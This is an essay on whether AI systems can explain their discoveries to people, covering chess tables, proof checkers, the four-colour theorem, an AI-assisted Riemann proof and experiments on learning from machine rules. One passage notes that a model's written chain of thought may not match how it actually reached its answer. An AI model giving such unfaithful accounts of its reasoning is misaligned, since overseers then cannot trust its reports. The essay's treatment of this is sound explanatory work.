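# Whether AI systems can teach people what they know, and what a real explanation from machine to human requires

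## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

For about half a century, computers have occasionally produced correct answers that people could not have reached on their own, and AI systems now do so in research mathematics. People can use such an answer without knowing why it is correct, but they often want to know why so that they can solve the next problem themselves. Whether AI systems can teach their findings to people is partly a question in computer science and partly one about how people learn.

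An early case is a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented in 1977. It played a single endgame, king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can win from almost every starting position, and chess masters can ordinarily do so against anyone. Thompson had worked backwards through all of the roughly four million positions, computed the best move in each, and stored the moves in a table. Michie and Johnston (1984) report in *The Creative Computer* that two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against the program and could not win, even after many attempts, although every position they faced was a winning one. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which players learn never to do in this endgame. Berliner and Day wanted to know the strategy behind these moves, but neither the program nor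 Thompson could supply one, because the table contained only the moves themselves.

The first question is whether a machine that outperforms people can increase their understanding. The second is what its explanation must contain to do so. Understanding here means grasping why something holds well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would change if a part were different. Berliner and Day would have understood the endgame, and not just memorised a few hundred entries from the table, if they could have won without the program from a position they had never seen, and explained why separating king and rook is safe in one position and fatal in another.

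### Networks, language models and proof checkers

Most of the systems that raise the question today are neural networks, which are harder to describe than Thompson's table. A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers. Its developers run it on examples, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the outputs are right, without anyone writing in the rules. When the trained network handles an input, it computes many intermediate values on the way to its output, and these values are its internal activity. What the network has learned about its subject is somewhere in that activity, but it isn't labeled.

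*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes a network that draws printed characters. An image of one character, 64 pixels by 64, has 4,096 pixels, but after training on more than 50,000 fonts the network can draw it from a list of 40 numbers. Carter and Nielsen average the lists for several bold fonts, subtract the average for several fonts that are not bold, and call the difference the bolding vector. If *z* is the list for some font and *b* is the bolding vector, then *z* + *αb* gives a bolder version of the same font, and *α* sets how much bolder. Researchers look for similar directions in the internal activity of much larger networks. A direction that stands for one idea the network uses is called a concept vector.

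The font network had also learned a rule of good design. When it makes a capital A bold, it moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, which keeps the hole at the top open and the letter legible. Professional type designers do the same. A crude program that only thickens the outline soon fills in the hole. The rule isn't written anywhere in the network, so Carter and Nielsen had to notice it by looking at the letters.

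A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, after training on an enormous amount of human writing. Many current models write out their working before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. This text may or may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, even though it reads like a person thinking aloud. The calculation that produced the words is separate from them, so somebody has to test whether the two match. Interpretability is the research that tries to find out what happens inside a model when it produces an output, and it includes the search for concept vectors.

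Mathematicians can also use proof checkers, such as Lean. Asterisk's *Automating Math* explains that a calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 but can't confirm a proof that the square root of two is irrational, because that takes a chain of reasoning in which every step must be sound. With a proof checker, a mathematician writes the proof as code and runs the checker on it. A small core program, the kernel, determines whether the proof is accepted. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the guarantee is strong because readers have to trust the kernel but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

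A proof that passes checking is a certificate that lets people confirm a result even if no one sees why it is true. Bhattacharya objects in *The Spectator* that journal proofs have always been more than this and at their best are explanations, whereas AI tends to produce "forests of syntax" that mathematicians struggle to follow. Berliner and Day had much the same complaint, though they had no reason to doubt the table.

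### What people already know, and what only the machine has found

Much of what AI teaches is already human knowledge. The mathematician Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes using AI to better understand mathematical ideas that interest him. When the ideas are established, a good explanation probably exists somewhere in human writing, and the model can help by finding it, rephrasing it and fitting it to the reader. If the model gets something wrong, the reader can catch the error by checking a textbook or asking a colleague.

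Much of this support disappears when a machine has discovered something that no person knows. There is no textbook, no expert can check the explanation, and people may not have words for the concepts involved. Excellent tutoring in first-year calculus is therefore only weak evidence that a model could explain its own discovery.

People have learned something about the human eye that only machines could detect at first. Neural networks can identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* cites one that scored 0.97 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph of each sex at random, it would rank the two correctly about 97 times in 100. Eye doctors had not known that men's and women's retinas differed visibly. Heat maps of the parts of the image that most affected the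 output did not reveal which features mattered. The same paper compares this to professional chess players having to study a program's moves to work out the reasons for them.

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* got further. The team trained its own network on the task, studied visualisations of what drove the network's outputs, and wrote down hypotheses about how male and female eyes might differ. The conference abstract *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* reports that the team re-tested nine of these on new images and five held up. In male eyes the blood vessels were longer, with more nodes and more branches. Vessels also covered more of the upper quarter nearest the temple, and the area around the optic disc was darker. The team then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done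 no better than chance, and no better than 31 people with no expertise. Afterwards, their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect.

This evidence has limits. Nobody needs a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, so the work is interesting mainly for its method, although *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* has used similar networks to study whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. The ophthalmologists learned to recognise a difference but not to understand it, because the training did not explain why male eyes should have longer vessels. People also did nearly all of the explaining. The network supplied the classifications and the raw material for the pictures, while the researchers formed the hypotheses, rejected the bad ones and ran the lessons.

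The meaning of "only the machine" also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Most people who use fonts wouldn't know the rule about keeping the hole in the A open, but it is routine for font designers. Anyone who claims that a machine has taught people something new should therefore specify which people didn't already know it.

### Explaining the subject and explaining the machine

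A person who asks a machine "why?" may want to know why its answer is true or how the machine produced it. The first question is about the subject, such as chess, eyes or numbers, and the second is about the machine.

The gap between them is as wide as it can be with Thompson's program. The description above, of a table filled in by working backwards, is a complete and accurate account of how the program picks its moves, but it would not help anyone win the endgame. Michie and Johnston imagine a chemist who asks a giant table of this kind why a certain reading points to a certain compound. Even an exact history of how the entry got into the table would teach the chemist little. Programs that store little and calculate a lot have a different problem. A chess program that searches ahead can print every line of play it considered, but the printout might contain a hundred million positions, far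 too many for a person to take in.

The retina study shows the same separation. The five confirmed differences are facts about eyes and would remain true even if the network had relied on something else, so measuring eyes cannot settle what the network used. The four hypotheses that failed on new images show that visualising the network does not settle what is true of eyes either.

Sometimes an accurate account of the machine would mislead a learner about the subject. Carter and Nielsen mention face-drawing networks in which adding the "smile" direction makes a face smile and also look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training photographs were smiling. Describing this correctly exposes a bias that the network's developers can then try to fix, but it would mislead a learner who took it to mean that smiling itself makes a face more feminine.

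The explanation a person needs depends on what they plan to do with it. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a diagnostic system has good reason to ask about the system itself. A doctor who hopes to make the diagnosis without the system has to learn about the disease, and an explanation of the system helps only to the extent that it teaches the doctor about the disease.

### Machines that extend thought

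The hope that computers might help people think better dates back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960). Licklider, a psychologist, had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. When he compared six experiments on how well people make out speech against noise, for example, it took several hours of calculation to put the data into comparable form and then a few seconds to see the answer. He proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Under that arrangement the person understands the work throughout, so the machine has little to explain. Licklider expected the arrangement to be temporary, because machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what only people then seemed able to do. He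 guessed that the interim could last 10 years or 500.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines augmenting a person's intellect as, among other things, helping them gain a useful grasp of situations that were previously too complex for them. Engelbart also observed that people don't learn in large leaps. They get through hard problems because their tools, language, methods and training break the problem into small steps, each building on the ones before. So if a machine correctly states a finding that is far from anything the learner already knows, someone still has to build the steps that lead to it.

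By the 1980s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, was alarmed by systems that their own operators could not understand. He and Johnston point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where between 100 and 200 alarms went off within the first few minutes, and to a highly automated Dutch steel mill that produced less than older plants. The mill's operators did not fully understand the programs that controlled it, so they stood back, intervened late and sometimes left the controls unattended. Michie and Johnston wanted designers to keep machines inside a "human window", the narrow range in which a machine uses similar amounts of calculation and memory to a person, even if the machines performed worse as a result. In 1988 Michie turned the idea into a standard called ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a machine to teach a person well enough that they perform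 better than they would after studying the same data alone.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recount in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that later definitions of machine learning kept only predictive accuracy as a criterion, because researchers could measure it easily and could not easily measure how comprehensible a system was. This favoured statistical methods, which include neural networks.

Carter and Nielsen revisited Engelbart's ideas in light of those networks. They distinguish outsourcing thought, where a person gives the computer a problem and gets back an answer, from changing thought, where the computer gives people new concepts and operations that they make their own, as Descartes did when he showed how to do geometry with algebra. Their font tool was a modest attempt to change thought. They wrote that a model would ideally identify the important principles it had learned and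 show them to the user, but in 2017 they thought this was a long way off.

The question became urgent in 2026. According to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026), it became clear from about mid-May that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. Proof checkers can certify these results faster than people can understand them. The mathematician Tao warned that August, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), that mathematicians might soon have a major theorem with a proof that passes every check but that nobody can explain.

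## Deciding what counts as an account of a machine's result

People who ask for an account of a machine's result may want any of three things. A certificate lets them confirm that the result is correct. A record of reasoning gives the steps the machine actually took to reach it. A teaching explanation aims to enable them to understand the result and use it without the machine. Tao warned about theorems that have a certificate but no teaching explanation. A result can also have only a teaching explanation or only a record of reasoning, and the four-colour theorem illustrates all of these cases.

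### Three accounts of one theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. Kempe supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. Like every map, it contains a country with five neighbours or fewer. If that country has only three neighbours, removing it leaves a smaller map, which four colours are enough to colour. When the country goes back in, its neighbours use at most three colours, leaving one free for it. The whole map therefore needs no more than four colours, which contradicts the assumption.

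A country is harder to colour when its four neighbours all have different colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. Kempe started at the red neighbour and followed every chain of red and green countries leading out of it. If no chain reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green along the chains turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the country in the middle. If a chain reaches the green neighbour, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow in the chains from the blue neighbour frees blue. Kempe made two swaps for a country with five neighbours, and these can interfere with each other.

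Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem for over a decade, according to Quanta Magazine (2023), and its key ideas reappear in the eventual proof. Percy Heawood, who found the error in 1890, used Kempe's colour swaps to prove that five colours are always enough. Kempe's paper therefore taught its readers a good deal about why maps need so few colours, although it did not prove the theorem. It also did not describe how anyone came up with the theorem, which began as a guess in the early 1850s.

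Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a correct proof of the four-color theorem in 1976. They kept Kempe's overall plan, as Secco and Pereira (2017) explain in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, but needed more than a thousand cases where Kempe had four, and a computer took over a month to check them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that was verified by the kernel of Coq, a proof checker. Gonthier's version is a certificate that the theorem is true, but it gives a reader who wants to know why four colors are enough little beyond the old plan and a very long list of successfully checked cases. It also doesn't record what Appel and Haken's computer did in 1976.

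*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which a mathematician trains a neural network to tell which maps four colours can cover. The network has never misclassified a map, and within about a minute it classifies all 1,834 cases from Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem as colourable. Suppose the mathematician also saves every number the network computed along the way. The file would be a complete and accurate record of how the network reached its output, but it would not prove the theorem, because nobody knows what procedure the numbers represent or whether it works for every map. Nobody could learn the theorem from the file either.

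When a proof is short, one text can serve as both certificate and explanation. Physics World describes a language model's solution to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had worked on for 60 years. The proof takes less than a page, so an expert who reads it can check it and has a good chance of seeing why the result holds.

### Which account to ask for

Someone who will use a result only as a starting point for other work needs just a certificate. Duede and Davey describe a 2023 case in which researchers used a language model to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points chosen from a grid with three positions along each axis, where no three chosen points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. The model wrote short programs that generated candidate sets, a scoring program ran them, and the best programs went back to the model to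 build on. In eight dimensions this produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Mathematicians could verify the set directly, without knowing how the model had come up with the program.

A certificate covers only the statement as written. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, gives an example involving the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. Zeta has no value at the point 1, but Lean assigns it a value there, which nobody had chosen. If that value had been zero, an early Lean version of the hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point 1. Anyone accepting a certificate should ask who wrote the statement and when, because a statement that experts settled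 before there was a proof deserves more trust than one the prover chose.

Trying to produce a certificate can also show where an argument fails. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had submitted a long paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to hunt for the error and suggested writing the proof in Lean. To do so, Fukui had to state separately a claim that the paper had skipped over. The argument depended on certain polynomials never taking a square value, but the paper had shown only the weaker property that they were not squares of polynomials. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at *t* = 0 it equals 1, a square number.

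When the decision is about the machine, as when a hospital is considering a diagnostic system, the right thing to ask for is a record of the machine's reasoning. Fields outside mathematics seldom have certificates, so records matter more in them. As Fukui points out, correctness in medicine depends on data and measurement, and a computer can re-run an analysis but cannot settle whether a measurement captured what it was meant to. A record is useful only if it is faithful to the machine's actual reasoning, and somebody has to check that separately.

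Mathematicians may want a record because the route to one result can lead to others. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The note names the older method that Alpöge had hoped to carry over and describes one decisive choice, credited to Claude. The release therefore included a certificate and part of a record, but no teaching explanation.

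People need a teaching explanation if they will have to work without the machine, extend the result or notice when it stops applying. A request for one should also say who the learner is. When the geometer William Thurston presented one of his proofs to a mixed workshop in 1980, some parts took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to analysts, while for other parts it was the other way round.

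### Knowing a theorem through a machine

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-colour proof changed what a proof is. As Secco and Pereira reconstruct his argument, proofs had traditionally been convincing, surveyable and open to translation into a formal language. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking the computer's part by hand would take longer than a lifetime. Mathematicians who accept it rely on a further premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. That premise is about equipment, and the evidence for it comes from experience. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem in the way scientists know the result of an experiment, and that it was the first theorem known this way.

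Tyler Burge replied in 1998 with a comparison to memory, which Duede and Davey set out and defend. A mathematician halfway through a proof remembers proving a lemma that morning and carries on. The mathematician is relying on the remembered reasoning, not running an experiment on their own brain, and the finished paper needs no premise about how reliable its author's memory is. Burge holds that people may trust a resource like memory unless they have some reason to doubt it. Trusting a thermometer is different because it goes beyond reasoning.

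Burge classes Appel and Haken's program with memory. It worked through the cases just as they would have, and at any moment they could in principle have said which case it was on and what it was doing. Their grounds for believing the theorem were the reasoning that the program carried out for them. Learning of a computer fault would have undermined those grounds, but they did not have to rule one out first.

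The reply depends on people knowing what the machine is doing. Burge contrasts the program with a genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A long run of correct answers would be good evidence that the genius is right again, but that evidence would come from a track record. Spectators had this sort of evidence in 1535, when Niccolò Tartaglia used a secret method to solve all thirty problems in a public contest on cubic equations. Duede and Davey think that neural networks and language models, taken alone, leave people in the same position, but that adding a proof checker changes this. If the model writes its proof in a formal language, and a program that people understand checks each step, people can rely on the checker as Appel and Haken relied on their program. They can do so even if the model is entirely opaque and the proof is far too long to read.

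Some philosophers still partly agree with Tymoczko. Dag Prawitz argued in 2008 that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. This disagreement matters little to someone deciding whether to use a theorem, because Tymoczko also thought that mathematicians knew the four-colour theorem.

For recent proofs, a more important difficulty is that people may be unable to understand the overall plan. Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in a proof as a whole. Readers of Appel and Haken's proof could understand its plan, though they could not check every step. When Alpöge released the Riemann files, nobody could check every step or understand the plan. Burge's argument, extended to proof checkers, gives people good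 grounds for believing that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give them the plan of the proof.

### What it takes to understand why

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston attributed the controversy over the four-colour proof to a wish to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and thought it had little to do with doubt. He wrote of mathematicians that "what we are producing is human understanding". He compared the controversy to the disappointment of a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds the list isn't what they wanted.

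Thurston had learned this partly from his own early career. He had proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important of them. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the field and students were being told to avoid it, although many approachable questions remained. Thurston blamed his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and his belief that other people mainly wanted answers. If a person's correct, published proofs can drive mathematicians out of a field, machine proofs that are much harder to read might too.

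*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget what prompted Thurston's essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used Thurston's work as an example of insight without a fully published proof, so he had a stake in the argument. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn said that understanding comes on many levels, and that someone of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own needs. The warning is reasonable, since less gifted mathematicians may depend more on written detail. Thurston also called formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being. That is no longer true, but his account of what mathematicians want does not depend on it.

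Thurston did not define understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, approaches the question through two proofs of one fact. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65 = 7² + 4². The first proof is a line of algebra:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying out both sides, but it gives no hint of where the right-hand side came from. The second proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. The norm of such a number is

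N(*a* + *bi*) = (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*) = *a*² + *b*²

so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Replacing *i* with −*i* throughout a calculation leaves the calculation valid, and from this it follows that N(*αβ*) = N(*α*)N(*β*). The product of two norms is therefore a norm, which is what the theorem states. Either proof is enough to certify the theorem, but the second also gives a reason.

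Avigad argues that understanding mathematics means having the abilities that let someone reason successfully. A teacher asked what it means for a student to understand complex analysis will describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply. Checking a proof line by line is only one such ability. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré's remark that most people also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another. Avigad deliberately leaves open whether the abilities belong to students, research communities or neural networks, so by this standard a machine could understand a theorem that no person understands.

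The philosopher Alison Hills's list of the abilities in *Understanding Why* (2016) can serve as a checklist. Let *p* be a fact and *q* the reason for it. A person who understands why *p* can do six things, illustrated here with questions about the sum-of-squares theorem.

| Ability | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Where does the second proof use the swap of *i* and −*i*? |
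| Explain why *p* in their own words | Why is the product always a sum of two squares? |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Norms multiply. What does that imply about sums of two squares? |
| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Norms also multiply if N(*a* + *b*√−2) = *a*² + 2*b*². What follows? |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Where do *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc* in the algebraic proof come from? |
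| Given a similar fact, supply its reason | Multiplying two numbers of the form *a*² + 3*b*² gives another. Why? |

The questions about similar cases are the most useful, because a person can recite an accurate explanation from memory without understanding it. It also helps to ask what would happen if part of the situation were different. Sums of three squares are a good test, since 3 = 1² + 1² + 1² and 5 = 2² + 1² + 0² are both sums of three squares, but their product, 15, is not. Someone who has only memorised the theorem might expect three squares to behave like two, while someone who understands it will ask whether there is a suitable number system whose norm is a sum of three squares, and there isn't.

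Philosophers disagree about how to describe these abilities, but their disagreement doesn't change the checklist. Hills calls them a kind of practical know-how. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that such abilities make up understanding but argues that they are the same ones people use in ordinary factual knowledge. Boston Review lists several recent accounts of mathematical understanding, no two alike. One, by Yacin Hamami and Rebecca Lea Morris, requires a person to reconstruct the plan behind a proof. This requirement would be a sensible addition to the checklist for very long machine proofs, where someone might follow any given page without knowing what it is for.

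### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

In December 2026 the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede took a harder line on the Riemann proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something that people can share and understand. Proofs have a special standing, they say, because they give people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle a reader can check the argument independently, which requires ideas that a person can grasp and pass on. Ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they work anyway is that somebody could turn them into complete formal proofs, and this has led many people to treat the formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

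Other writers support part of this view. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to do what mathematicians need it to do. Kempe's paper is a reasonably good example of why it isn't necessary. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, Enayat (2026) recalls a machine that Yehuda Rav imagined in 1999, which answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs existed only to establish truth, the machine would make them pointless. Rav thought mathematicians would still need proofs because they contain methods and connections that a true-or-false answer doesn't.

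The main reply is that truth and understanding are separate goods, and a checked proof supplies the first. Fukui divides a referee's work into judging correctness, fidelity to the intended statement, significance, clarity and credit. A proof checker does the first and part of the second. Fukui calls the rest an "understanding debt", which falls to people because methods spread only through human understanding. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a machine producing an opaque but valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians could have relied on the theorem from then on, but they would still have had to find the ideas that make the real proof matter. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, seems to think of the Riemann proof in this way. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", which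 presupposes that it is true.

The reply is more convincing on whether an unreadable proof is a proof. Anyone with a computer can re-run the check on the Riemann files, so people need not take Alpöge's or Anthropic's word for the theorem. They do have to trust the kernel and the formal statement, but Duede himself argued in 2024, with Davey, that relying on a checker people understand is enough for mathematical knowledge even when no person could read the proof. Paul Teller had made a simpler point against Tymoczko in 1980. He said that when he could not follow a good mathematician's proof, it was still a proof in the ordinary sense.

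Requiring a proof to be intelligible in practice would also exclude too much. The classification of the finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole. De Toffoli and Duede could answer that somebody understood each part and could explain it to others, which does distinguish it from the Riemann files. But an AI proof may meet that condition later. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that an unreadable proof may have an equivalent readable one, and that the two differ largely in length, because the readable one uses familiar concepts in place of long stretches of code. If an argument counted as a proof only once someone understood it, the Riemann hypothesis would become proved when someone finished reading the argument, even though it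 had not changed.

De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what mathematicians should aim for. A community that treats a certificate as the end of the work will reward people for producing more certificates. Fukui, who disagrees with them about truth, also complains that the present system gives little credit for explaining someone else's proof. An AI system might write an excellent exposition of the Riemann proof, but Fukui would consider the proof explained only once people can use its ideas, and the exposition alone can't show that they can.

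## Testing whether a person has learned from a machine

An examiner can test whether people can use an idea by giving them new problems to solve without the machine and comparing their results with those of people who never had the machine's explanation. Asking learners whether they understood is quicker but much less reliable, because people often feel they understand something when they don't.

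Michie built this kind of test into ultra-strong machine learning, the highest of three standards he proposed in 1988. A system meets his weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data, as most modern systems' predictions do. To meet the strong standard, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, for example as written rules. A system that prints ten thousand correct rules would meet this standard even if nobody could follow them. Only the ultra-strong standard requires people to learn more from the system than from the data alone.

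### Rules that students could use but not find

When Muggleton and colleagues took up the ultra-strong standard, they knew of no documented attempt to apply it. To measure how well people comprehend a rule, the team borrowed a method from school reading tests, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. Let *S* be a population of people, *E* a set of examples, and *M*(*E*) the rules that a machine *M* has learned from those examples. Then *C*(*S*, *E*) is the average accuracy with which people from *S* classify new, randomly chosen cases after briefly studying the examples. *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*)) is their average accuracy after briefly studying the machine's rules. They answer without looking back at the material. The machine meets the ultra-strong standard when

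*C*(*S*, *E*) < *C*(*S*, *M*(*E*))

A result of this kind applies only to the population that took the test. Rules that raise the scores of computing students may not help schoolchildren.

The team gave 43 cognitive science students in Germany a puzzle about an invented chemistry laboratory. The students saw a list of which substances turned into which others through two reactions, q1 and q2. They also saw test results for ten pairs of substances, five of them "exothermic" and five not. The hidden rule was that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from the first substance to the second. For example, ae turns into aj, and aj turns into ap, so the pair ae and ap is exothermic. Metagol, a program that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples, found the rule and output it as four lines, one for each combination of the two reactions.

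Twenty-two students had to work out the rule from the examples. Thirteen of them wrote down an attempt, and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new pairs. They then saw Metagol's rules, and their average on a similar test rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to work them out from the examples, averaged 4.33. The best comparison is between 1.76 and 4.33, because the scores come from different people and neither group had taken an earlier test.

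The score of 1.76 slightly exaggerates how badly the first group did. Five of the seven questions were true-or-false, so guessing would have earned about 2.5 points on those alone, but many students probably ticked "don't know" instead. The team also excluded the one student who had found the rule and got full marks, and including that student raises the average to about 2.0. The gap is still large after both corrections.

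Muggleton's team concluded that some relations are hard for people to find from examples but easy to apply once someone explains them. This makes sense for the chemistry puzzle, since finding the rule means searching through many possible patterns and applying it means checking for two linked steps. But the rule had the same structure as the grandparent relation, with q1 standing for "father of" and q2 for "mother of", so the students already had the concept they needed. A machine's real discovery might depend on a concept that nobody has.

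An earlier experiment with 78 students suggests how much a familiar concept helps. The students read rules for four family relations, each labelled only "p", answered seven questions about each, and said what p meant. For the hardest relation, those who recognised it as "ancestor" averaged 5.75, and those who gave it a wrong name averaged 3.08. This may be because more able students did better at both tasks, but asking learners to name or describe a rule is still an easy extra check on whether they understand it. The team had also expected intermediate concepts to help. For example, defining "parent" first cuts the rules for "great-grandparent" from eight to three. Intermediate concepts seemed to raise scores only in the most difficult version of the task, where the names were meaningless, and even there the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.09).

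### When a correct rule makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that a correct explanation can also lower people's scores. They first tried to teach noughts and crosses to undergraduates, schoolchildren and online volunteers, and saw no consistent effect. The team thought that the adults already played too well to improve and that the explanations overwhelmed the children. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Each territory holds one or more resources, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and wins correspond exactly to those of noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

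A rule-learning program learned how to win from positions one, two or three moves from victory. In the main analysis, 29 people were given practice positions and told the right moves. Another 29 had the same practice and also received explanations of the program's rules in words and pictures. In these rules, a "pair" means two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free.

| Position | The program's rule | Effect of explaining it |
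|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a set of three | None detected |
| Win in two moves | Leave yourself with two pairs and your opponent with none | Higher scores (*p* = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Make one pair, let your opponent block it, then play the two-move win | Lower scores (*p* = 0.005) |

All three rules are correct. To explain why only one of them helped, Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two bounds.

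The first bound limits how complicated a rule can be. The team assumed that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules of the same form, and estimated the number of possibilities. If a program has *n* clauses, each following one of *m* templates and containing up to *j* conditions, and if there are *c* basic concepts to build with, there are at most

*m*ⁿ × *c*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

possible programs. In the Island Game *m* = 4, *c* = 2 and *j* = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Judging by what participants wrote about their strategies, the team put the limit at two clauses for the online volunteers and four for a small group of students. That means about a thousand possibilities for the volunteers and a million for the students. The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion. People who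 try to learn a rule beyond their limit may pick up only part of it, and do worse than if they had relied on their own methods.

The second bound is that using the rule must take less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The team estimated effort by adding up the symbols a person would have to keep track of at each step. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine cells. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because players already look for a winning move. The rule for winning in two moves saves a lot of effort, because players can count pairs instead of imagining every reply the opponent might make.

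On this theory, a rule that breaks the first bound does harm, and one that breaks the second brings no benefit. A rule inside both bounds can help, but is not guaranteed to. The evidence is thin, because the team estimated the limits of two and four clauses from the same trial that was supposed to test them, and the evidence for each bound comes from only one kind of position. Anyone writing an explanation can still use the window as a guide, by counting how many separate conditions readers must hold in mind and checking that following the rule is easier than managing without it.

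A rule that is too big to learn at once can sometimes be taught in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) asked people with no programming background to put fruit in order of weight using only a balance. Some learned how to merge two sorted rows into one before they practised sorting, while others practised sorting first. Those who learned merging first were better at sorting, and some rediscovered the method of splitting a pile, sorting the parts and merging them. This fits Engelbart's observation that people work through hard problems in small steps.

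### Explanations written by language models

In the game and sorting experiments, researchers turned the machine's rules into readable explanations using templates written by hand. Writing these templates takes an expert's time for every new subject. In 2025, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether language models could write the explanations instead.

The subject was how to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A test supplies power at some point in the circuit. If the lamp comes on, the fault is before that point, and if the lamp stays off, the fault is after it. The best test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible. If a fraction *f* of the suspects is in the smaller group, the test is expected to provide

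*H*(*f*) = −*f* log₂ *f* − (1 − *f*) log₂(1 − *f*)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven provides about 0.54. The team scaled the scores so that the best available test earned 1 and a test that revealed nothing earned 0.

A rule-learning program worked out this strategy from circuits. Two language models that specialise in code described the program's rules in English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation. Three models, two of which had written some of the explanations, then scored them, and the researchers chose from the top quarter. All participants trained on circuits and then answered five questions on each of three types of problem that the strategy works for: circuits, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

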